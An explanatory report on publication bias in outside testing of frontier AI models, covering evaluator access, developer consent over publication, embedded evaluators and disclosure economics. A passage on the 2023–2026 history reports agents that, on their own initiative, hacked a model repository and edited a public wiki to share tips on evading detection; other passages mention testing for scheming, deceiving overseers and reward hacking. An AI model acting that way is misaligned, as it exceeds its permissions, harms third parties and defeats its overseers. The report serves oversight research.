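# Publication Bias in External AI Evaluation: Unreported Tests, Developer Consent and Dependence on Future Access

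## How outside testing of AI models works and how results reach the public

In external AI evaluation, an organisation other than the company that built an AI model (its developer) tests the model or checks the developer's claims about its safety. The developers of the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others) run such tests themselves before a release, and since 2023 they have also let outside organisations evaluate their models. These evaluators look mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into computer networks, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving the people who oversee the model.

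Only some of what outside evaluators find becomes public. The developer usually grants their access, can usually withdraw it, and often has a say in what they publish, so the published findings may not be a fair sample of all the findings. If what a result shows affects whether it is published, the public record has publication bias. How likely that is depends a good deal on how developers and evaluators arrange the testing.

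### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the outside evaluator mentioned most often, is a nonprofit funded by donations, though developers also give it model access and usage credits. Its best-known measurement, the "time horizon", is how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own, measured by the hours the task would take a skilled human. METR also assesses the risk that developers lose control of their own systems, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

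The other private evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research studies scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour more broadly, including manipulation, rogue agents and risks to children. SecureBio tests models' biological knowledge, and its Virology Capabilities Test has become a standard measure of what models know about practical laboratory work with viruses. Irregular, a security firm, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks.

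Two evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for cyber and biological capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, focuses on capabilities relevant to national security. They don't need funding from developers but do need their cooperation to get access to a model before release.

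Evaluators also do different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three: open-ended testing by an outside team using its own methods, review of the developer's methods, and probing by subject experts, who try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey. OpenAI chose a methods review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The worst-case test meant retraining the model to be as harmful as possible, which few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to do. The reviewers spent several weeks on OpenAI's methods and results, and OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Only open-ended testing gives evaluators results of their own that they could publish, since reviewers and surveyed experts give opinions on someone else's results.

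### One engagement, stage by stage

An engagement is a single agreed project in which a developer gives an evaluator access. The public learns little about how most engagements ran, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one in advance. The work was due to start in early December 2026, so its findings are not yet available.

An outside test begins when a developer invites an evaluator and the two agree on what it will cover. In November 2026, Transluce and OpenAI agreed that Transluce staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices examining the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading). OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. It pays for the computing, but Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. Some decline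 and others accept, but payment never depends on the results.

Transluce then gets access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. It also gets selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce has said it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

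Outside testers usually get less access than this before a model's release. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints (snapshots of the unreleased model) and a selection of its own test results. Teams working on biology and cybersecurity also got versions without the usual safeguards, because when a model refuses to answer, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal.

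Testing is often hurried. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and find bugs in their own set-up. A short testing period therefore makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability, which is then missing from the public record even though nobody chose to hide it.

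METR also limits what its own staff know about an evaluation. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes. Colleagues outside the project are not supposed to know which developer is involved. METR also warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, since a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that handles other companies' secrets, but they leave outsiders almost no way to learn of an engagement that neither party has announced.

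After testing, the evaluator writes up its findings, and the developer normally sees them first. For example, OpenAI will receive Transluce's report before release and may ask for redactions of particular non-public information. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The contract determines what the public sees. Transluce's contract lets it control the report's text but bars it from publishing results about internal-only models.

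### Why the developer holds the key

Anyone who can pay for a released model can test it. An academic or a journalist can run thousands of questions through the commercial product and publish the answers without the developer's invitation. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage caps may leave the evaluator with too few runs for a statistically sound result. These tests also happen only after the model has been released to the public.

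An unreleased model runs only on computers that its developer controls, so outsiders can question it only if the developer lets them. There are three levels of access. "Black-box" access lets an evaluator send questions and read replies. "Grey-box" access also shows some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. "White-box" access gives full access to the model, including the right to retrain it. Developers have mostly offered black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought.

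Outsiders have even less access to internal data. Only the company holds the records needed to tell whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its graders, or whether the model misbehaved while the company's own engineers were using it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's approach is to show the material to evaluators and have them report their conclusions.

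Law does little to change this. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks its signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, does not specify what that means in practice. Companies also often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. Findings about released models can become public without anyone's permission, but findings about unreleased models and a company's internal affairs become public only through arrangements that the developer has accepted. Selection could therefore arise mainly in this second group of findings.

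### Routes to the public

The public gets the fullest account when the evaluator publishes its own report. METR and Irregular did this for GPT-5, and Apollo Research did it for OpenAI's earlier model o1, in each case after OpenAI had reviewed the text for confidentiality and accuracy. METR also published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Such reports can include conclusions that are unwelcome to the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR based the review on a private version of the risk report and a good deal of other non-public data.

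An evaluator's own report can still lack important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied that review, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions because it had secured the right to do so.

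Much outside testing reaches the public only as a summary in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks when it releases the model. This puts the result where people look for it when they start using the model, but the developer decides how much space the card gives an outside test. A result can also appear in the tester's own report, which lets readers compare the two accounts.

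A pooled report covers several developers at once and can describe a worrying behaviour without naming the model that showed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the leading example, examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their own companies. METR tested internal models, reviewed non-public evidence and surveyed 349 technical staff. According to METR (2026), it then wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear, and METR published a single public report over which they had no editorial control. Pooling probably makes it easier for a developer to take part, since an embarrassing result need not be linked to its name, but readers may be unable to tell which product to worry about.

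Those private company reports are examples of the remaining route, a private briefing to the developer. The developer learns what the evaluator found and may fix it, while the public hears nothing or gets a condensed version. Some work is meant mainly for the developer. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Although a private briefing leaves the public record unchanged, it can do plenty of good, because only the developer can change the model.

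### From the 2023 pilots to embedded evaluators

Outside testing began with informal pilots in the first half of 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 and Claude before release under confidentiality agreements. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, and by GPT-5 in 2025 it was coordinating outside teams on autonomy, scheming, laboratory biology and cyberattack. METR's four-company exercise followed in early 2026. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had, on their own initiative, hacked Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later found OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier episode, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to share tips on evading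 detection.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive responded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), committing the company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and calling on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would work inside the developer, verify that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Nolan, they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day. Within a week outside experts answered with an open letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that listed conditions for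 such arrangements (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

Anthropic was the first to act, and by mid-October it had six METR employees in its offices, with company equipment and internal tools. METR was to publish the results. Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is compatible with the September pledge if "editorial control" means control over conclusions, but it leaves the company some power over the evidence readers see.

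OpenAI set out its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

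Apollo Research has the largest announced role at OpenAI, with six people for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. It has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching any definite finding.

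## What publication bias means here, with a worked example

A body of published results has publication bias when the chance that a result is published depends on what it shows. In outside tests of AI models, the results most at risk of going unpublished are adverse findings, which a developer would prefer the public not to see, such as a dangerous capability, bad behaviour or a safeguard that is easy to get around. Readers will think too well of the models if adverse findings are less likely to be published than favourable ones, and too badly of them if adverse findings are more likely to be published.

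This definition applies whatever the motive for withholding results. A developer may justifiably withhold an entire biological test because the details would help someone make a weapon. But reassuring results rarely contain such details, so withholding tests for this reason removes more adverse findings than favourable ones and biases the published record.

### A hundred engagements

Suppose developers and evaluators carry out 100 engagements, each with a single result, and that 70 results are favourable and 30 are adverse. Suppose also that 90% of the favourable results and 50% of the adverse ones become public. These numbers are invented, and a real engagement usually produces both favourable and adverse findings, but the example is enough to show how the bias works.

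The public sees 63 favourable results and 15 adverse ones, so the published adverse share is 15 of 78, or 19%, when the true share is 30%. Someone who has read every published report will still underestimate the adverse share by more than a third.

The other 22 engagements produced 7 favourable results and 15 adverse ones. If readers have a list of all 100 engagements, they can cross off the 78 with published results. Each unpublished engagement has a 15 in 22 chance (68%) of being adverse, but to calculate that figure readers also need to estimate how much more likely favourable results are to be published. Without that estimate, they can still use the list to work out a range. The 22 missing results might all be favourable or all be adverse, so the true number of adverse findings is between 15 and 37.

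Readers seldom have such a list. If there are also 100 models that no outsider has tested, and the same 30% would have adverse results if tested, readers can't tell them apart from the 22 silent engagements. They then face 122 silent cases, 45 of them adverse, and the adverse share of silent cases falls to 37%.

| | Favourable | Adverse | Adverse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 engagements | 70 | 30 | 30% |
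| Published | 63 | 15 | 19% |
| Tested, nothing published | 7 | 15 | 68% |
| Never tested | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| All silent cases together | 77 | 45 | 37% |

A reader who knew nothing about a model would put the chance of an adverse finding at 30%, so the absence of a published result barely changes the estimate. With 1,000 untested models in the pool, the estimate would be 31% (315 of 1,022), almost the same as knowing nothing.

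If *a* is the true adverse share and *r* is the publication rate for adverse findings divided by the rate for favourable ones (here 50/90), the published adverse share is *ar* / (*ar* + 1 − *a*). This equals *a* only when *r* is 1, unless all the results are adverse or none are. Because only the ratio of the two rates matters, publishing 5% of adverse findings and 9% of favourable ones would also give a published share of 19%, although over 90% of the findings would be missing. Anyone who knew *r* could use the formula to recover the true 30%, but *r* depends on the unpublished results, so it can't be calculated from the published ones alone.

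### Secrecy, bad luck and bad tests

A record can be incomplete or wrong without publication bias. Suppose developers suppress half of all results, whatever they show. The public then sees 35 favourable results and 15 adverse ones, and the adverse share is the correct 30%. Readers still have a fair sample, and they can't infer anything about a result from the fact that it is missing. The economics paper *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) calls a disclosure policy "nonstrategic" if the probability of disclosing something is independent of what it is.

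A publication rule can distort the record even if it applies regardless of results. For example, the clause that stops Transluce publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models covers good and bad results alike. Suppose that 50 of the 100 engagements concern internal models, which are newer and more capable, and that these account for 20 of the 30 adverse findings. If every result about the other 50 is published, readers see 10 adverse findings in 50 engagements, or 20%, when the rate across all 100 is 30%. That error is about as large as the one in the worked example. But this is a gap in coverage, which is less of a problem than publication bias because readers who know the rule know which models the record leaves out.

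Completing more engagements reduces the error from small samples but not from publication bias. If evaluators complete only five engagements in a year and publish them all, there is a 17% chance that none will be adverse, even at a true rate of 30%. That chance shrinks as the number of engagements grows. But with 1,000 engagements and the publication rates in the earlier example, the public would see 150 adverse results among 780, which is still 19%, and would probably trust the figure more because the sample is larger.

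Evaluators can also miss problems. Suppose every result is published, but the evaluators overlook 10 of the 30 problems because they are rushed. The record then contains 20 adverse findings in 100 results. Readers who see a figure of about 20% can't tell whether someone withheld results or the evaluators had too little time. The difference matters because releasing withheld results would correct the figure only in the first case.

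### Bias towards alarm

If the two publication rates are swapped, so that 90% of adverse findings and 50% of favourable ones are published, the public sees 27 adverse results among 62, or 44%, which is higher than the true rate of 30%. An unpublished result is now probably favourable, since only 3 of the 38 are adverse. This pattern is plausible, because a researcher who spends a week trying and failing to break a released chatbot's safeguards may well decide there is nothing to write up.

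Ben-Porath and his co-authors have a model with room for both tendencies. An observer wants to know how well a project turned out. The agent who runs the project wants the observer to think well of it, and a challenger wants the opposite. Each of them may or may not hold proof of the outcome. The agent shows any proof that beats what the observer would assume from silence, and the challenger shows any proof that falls short of it. Which kind of news goes missing therefore depends on who tends to hold the evidence. For unreleased AI models that is mostly the developer, while critics can gather their own evidence about released ones, so the two parts of the public record could lean in different directions. (Which way they lean in practice is a matter for later evidence.)

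Two biased decisions can also cancel out. Suppose evaluators write up every adverse finding but only 60% of the favourable ones, and developers then approve every favourable report but only 60% of the adverse ones. The public sees 42 favourable results and 18 adverse ones, so the adverse share is 30%, the same as among all the findings. Evidence that developers block adverse reports is therefore not enough to show that the public record is too favourable without also knowing which findings evaluators leave out.

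### Where results drop out

Selection can happen when a developer decides whether to start an engagement, when the parties decide whether to report it, and when someone decides what goes into the report.

Besides deciding whether an engagement starts, a developer can often decide when. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says assessments can take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced when the evaluator chooses. A developer that chooses the timing can avoid inviting evaluators while it suspects trouble. Suppose developers call off 10 of the 30 engagements that would have ended badly. The record then has 20 adverse results out of 90, or 22%, even if every result is published. This isn't strictly publication bias, because the cancelled engagements produced no results to suppress, but it misleads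 readers in much the same way. A complete list of engagements wouldn't expose it.

Many models go untested for ordinary reasons. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that evaluations tend to focus on the most prominent and commercially influential systems, so an obscure model may have no outside test simply because no outsider was interested.

Charnock, Williams and their co-authors distinguish four levels of disclosure at the reporting stage: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. In the worked example, the step from nothing to a bare statement accounts for the difference between the 37% reader and the 68% reader, even though the statement contains no findings.

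A published report can also omit its most important finding. If editing removes the adverse finding from 5 of the 15 published adverse reports, readers will count 10 adverse results in 78, or 13%. Such omissions are hard to notice when readers don't know what the evaluator tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, though evaluators and developers sometimes publish more detail elsewhere.

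A report can be accurate and still leave out important early results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to investors. Investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can drop a bad early stretch and show only the recent weeks. A report on the last checkpoint of an AI model, without mentioning earlier ones, leaves readers in a similar position. This omission can be reasonable, since the developer may have fixed the early problems and the public will only use the final version. But readers who want to know how often training produces a dangerous model need the early checkpoints too.

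These stages interact, and closing one gap may widen another. *Disclosure and Choice* contains a small example of how the power to hide results changes what people do in the first place. An agent can pick a project worth 4 for certain, or a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal chances and so is worth 3 on average. The observer can't see which one the agent picks, or whether the agent has proof of the outcome. If the observer expects the safe project, silence suggests a value of 4. The agent then does better to gamble, show a 6 and keep quiet about a 0. If *q* is the chance that proof turns up, the expected reward for gambling is 4 + *q*. (The observer sees this coming, so in the end the agent gambles, convinces nobody and is worse off.)

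An outside test is this kind of gamble for a developer. The right to withhold a bad result makes inviting an evaluator less risky, and some engagements may take place only because the developer has that right. Without it, developers might publish more of what evaluators find but invite them less often. Whether the public would gain depends on how many engagements would disappear, which can't be determined from the theory.

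### Why silence ought to give bad news away

A well-known argument, which economists call unravelling, holds that none of this should matter much because people who hide bad news reveal that they have it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a seller of boxed apples. The seller is not allowed to lie about how many apples a box contains but can be vague or say nothing. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number.

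If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the label says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result in the same year: buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

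The seller with the fullest box discloses how full it is so that buyers don't assume it is average. That lowers the average of the remaining boxes, so the seller with the next fullest box discloses too, and so on.

If the readers in the worked example have a list of all 100 engagements, they put the chance that an unpublished one is adverse at 68%. The developers with the seven unpublished favourable results can remove that suspicion by publishing, so they do. That leaves 15 unpublished results, all adverse. Some will be mild, and a developer with a mild one would rather readers knew it than assumed it was as bad as the average of the 15, so it publishes too. This continues until only the worst finding is unpublished, and readers can infer that it is the worst. If developers and readers behaved this way, consent clauses would do little harm and a rule requiring publication would be unnecessary.

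### Why it fails when nobody knows whether there was a test

The apple argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the firm's future earnings. One explanation from that work is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) summarise it in *Random Disclosure Costs*, people can't prove they are uninformed, so an informed manager with bad news can pretend to have no information.

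The apples show how much this changes. Suppose that half of all sellers have never counted their apples and can't prove it, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Sellers who haven't counted must stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who has counted and found 20 will happily join them. Buyers allow for this, and they value an unlabelled box at *t* apples, the average for all the unlabelled boxes:

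*t* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *t*/100 × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/100)

The first term on the top line represents sellers who haven't counted, and the second represents those who counted fewer than *t* apples. The solution is about 41, so every informed seller with fewer than 41 apples keeps quiet. Even a little doubt about whether a seller has counted lets many sellers hide low counts. If only one seller in ten hasn't counted, *t* is still about 24, and nearly a quarter of the informed sellers keep quiet.

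With AI models, the doubt is considerable. The 100 untested models in the worked example correspond to the uncounted boxes, and they lower the figure from 68% to 37%. A developer with an adverse finding can publish it and remove all doubt, or say nothing and leave readers at 37%. An honest developer also can't easily prove that it never commissioned a test. Medicine's best-known answer to this problem is to have researchers register drug trials before the results are in, so that people can notice when a result is missing.

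*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* shows why outsiders can't tell whether a missing result was withheld or never measured, although it covers developers' own reporting and not outside tests. Developers' reports were weak in areas where bad findings could bring reputational or regulatory trouble, and scored near zero on environmental impact, privacy and labour. This pattern suggests concealment, but people interviewed for the research also described a lack of meaningful evaluations and of staff to carry them out.

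Disclosure may also have a cost, which makes silence even harder to interpret. An evaluation report might give away a trade secret, so a developer could reasonably withhold a result that is only decent. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu model a case where only the discloser knows this cost, and show that it needn't stop unravelling. If disastrous outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that even people with poor results will disclose them despite the cost, to rule out something worse. They also fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts. A substantial share of these forecasts contained bad news, which the classical models with a fixed cost can't explain.

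So companies do volunteer bad news, and the worked example, where half the adverse findings are disclosed, is more realistic in this respect than the apples example. If disclosure is free and sellers care only about the price, no seller would reveal a number below what buyers assume from silence. A developer may reveal such a result anyway, for example because a contract lets the evaluator publish it or because the developer fears that someone will find out later.

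That fear has some basis. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, noticed that managers can reveal that they had been withholding information. If investors learn some bad news on their own and the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors realise that the managers had it all along. A developer that responded to an incident by producing an old and only mildly worrying outside test would expose itself in the same way.

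### Whether readers are suspicious enough

Unravelling also requires an audience that assumes the worst when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a two-player laboratory game. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and must either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

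By Grossman's reasoning, a sender with a 5 should reveal it, then a sender with a 4, and so on, until only a sender with a 1 has no reason to do so. A receiver who hears nothing should therefore guess 1. A completely trusting receiver, who thinks silence is uninformative, would guess 3.

Unravelling was incomplete, as senders revealed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent. The experimenters also asked the players what they expected each other to do. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they thought receivers would respond. They withheld unfavourable numbers because they expected, correctly on average, that receivers wouldn't be suspicious enough.

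The receivers had an easy task because they knew for certain that the sender had a number. Someone reading about an AI model often doesn't know whether an outside test took place, so they have more excuse for ignoring silence. The receivers also trusted silent senders too much when they didn't regularly find out what those senders had hidden. Readers of AI evaluations rarely find out either, because a result that a developer withholds usually stays unpublished.

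## Tests that produced no public report

In an unreported engagement, a developer gives an outside evaluator access but the findings never become public. Unlike the 22 silent engagements in the worked example, real ones differ in how much outsiders know about them. Sometimes nobody outside the two organisations knows about the engagement. A developer may mention outside testing without naming the tester, or both names may be public while the findings stay private. Findings may also appear only in a pooled report, so readers learn what evaluators found across a group of companies but not which company each finding concerns.

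These differences matter because readers can infer more from silence when they know that a test took place, as the worked example showed. With a name, journalists and legislators also know whom to ask.

### Engagements that nobody has announced

Outsiders can't list the engagements that are still secret, so they can only study the rules evaluators work under and arrangements that were disclosed late.

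METR uses codenames for unreleased models as part of a wider confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels and also covers METR's relationships with developers. Under the policy as of February 2026, colleagues are supposed to say "playful-panda lab" instead of the company's name, even when they both know which company it is. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

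The policy also restricts general remarks. Staff may compare two developers' models using public results, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that no developer has a model that comes close to being able to do a given task, because such a remark from METR would reveal something about unreleased models. METR also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Staff are therefore unlikely to hint at an unpublished finding, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

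These rules protect developers' secrets and apply regardless of what a test shows, so they don't create publication bias on their own. But if a developer blocked a report on an unreleased model, outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

The best-known arrangement to be disclosed late involved a mathematics benchmark, not a safety test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released FrontierMath, a collection of original and very hard problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its model o3 and said it had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's staff later explained that their contract had prevented them from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 launch. Some of the mathematicians who wrote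 the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch said it was keeping some back as a check. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from using more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

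Readers were not told that the company reporting a high score had paid for the test and held most of the answers, though nobody suppressed a test result in this case. The contract kept that relationship secret even after Epoch had published the work the company paid for. A similar clause in a contract for safety testing could keep the public from learning that the testing took place at all.

### Unnamed testers and unnamed developers

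In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked developers whether they had commissioned independent tests of a particular model for dangerous capabilities before release, and from whom. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose "yes", but then wrote that it intended to share its model with certain independent organisations and added, "we prefer not to disclose their identities".

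The rest of Zhipu's answers describe generous terms. Its evaluators could have more than three weeks of continuous access, with the safety filters off and no query limit. OpenAI reported giving its evaluators more than two weeks, with caps on queries. Zhipu also said that evaluators could publish independently after release without its approval. However, because Zhipu didn't name them, readers don't know where to look for the results. If readers find nothing, they can't tell whether the evaluators didn't publish or the tests never took place. Some evaluators may prefer anonymity, but Zhipu presented it as the company's preference.

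xAI gave the survey a more useful answer: it had commissioned no such tests. A developer can't easily prove such a statement, but making it falsely is risky, because the evaluator would know. If readers believe the answer, they can move the model from the silent cases to the untested ones.

Google also left testers unnamed in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, which described safety testing by independent outside groups. When it announced Gemini 3 that November, however, it named several organisations that had tested the model or had early access to it, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Therefore, not all outside testers demanded anonymity.

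Sometimes the developer involved is not named. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's website as saying that it had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI "and other companies" to pilot informal evaluations before release. METR now lists 15 published evaluation reports. It marks 12 of them as partnerships with a developer, and all 12 concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the list contains no evaluation report from the work with the other companies. There may have been little to report, since the aim was to try out procedures, and a pilot can produce lessons about logistics without any result about a model. Outsiders can't check this with the companies because they aren't named.

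### Named evaluators with nothing to show

METR's 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude is the clearest case of an evaluator with no control over whether its findings became public. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, all of the work was under a nondisclosure agreement, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect release decisions. For these reasons, and because its access was too limited for a proper evaluation, METR asks people not to say that it audited either model.

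Yet the public did hear about this work. METR lists a report on GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4 came out, and OpenAI described the testing and its limits in GPT-4's system card. The evaluators, who then belonged to the Alignment Research Center, couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. They would have needed both to judge reliably whether the launched model had dangerous abilities.

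So under a nondisclosure agreement, the developer decides whether the findings can be published. The two companies were evidently willing to release a tentative and fairly mild result, but we can't tell from this case whether they would have released a frightening one.

The public learned less from Google's work with AVERI, a nonprofit that develops methods for auditing AI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" test of Gemini, which was the subject of a joint technical report that August. Google never saw AVERI's questions, which it could have used to train the model to answer them well. Nor did AVERI see the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a competitor would most like to steal. Checks built into the hardware were meant to assure each side that the other was running the agreed software, although AVERI still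 had to trust Google's part in the process.

AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale quantitative ones. The public knows who tested Gemini and by what method, but no safety score was published. That is excusable because the purpose was to find out whether the method worked, and a score from a small trial could have misled people in either direction. The same outcome would be much harder to excuse after a full-scale test, because a method that keeps each side's secrets from the other does not by itself make the result public.

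A test may also have no public report because the evaluator had no separate results to publish. METR names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but it lists no evaluation report on an Amazon model. METR did review Amazon's own tests of its Nova Premier model for signs that it could automate AI research, and Amazon reported that its outside reviewers agreed that the model was safe. If that review was the pilot, METR probably never had separate results to publish. Readers have only Amazon's summary of METR's opinion, but they lose less than they would if METR's own test results had been suppressed.

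### What governments have tested

The UK AI Security Institute has said that it tested more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used those tests to show how capabilities and safeguards were changing across the field, rather than to judge individual models. The institute published far fewer reports on single, named models. The best known are two that it wrote with its US counterpart in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Most of the models it tested in those two years therefore seem to have no report of their own from the institute, though developers' system cards describe some of the tests.

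OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, before the release of o3, the UK institute tested the model's cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities, along with an early version of its safeguards. The US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. OpenAI says it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides what is relevant.

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their work with the US and UK governments. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, government researchers found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute welcomed the two accounts and directed readers to the companies' websites for details. It also credited the companies with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards,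 without which the work couldn't have gone ahead.

The developers publicised these adverse findings, which counts against the idea that companies hide everything unwelcome. But the work was meant to find and fix vulnerabilities, and a company that has fixed a flaw can present the fix as a success. A company that hasn't fixed it has good reason to say nothing, because publishing the details would help attackers. Delay is therefore reasonable while the flaw remains open. If a flaw proves too hard to fix, however, the delay never ends, and readers see mostly the flaws that developers managed to repair.

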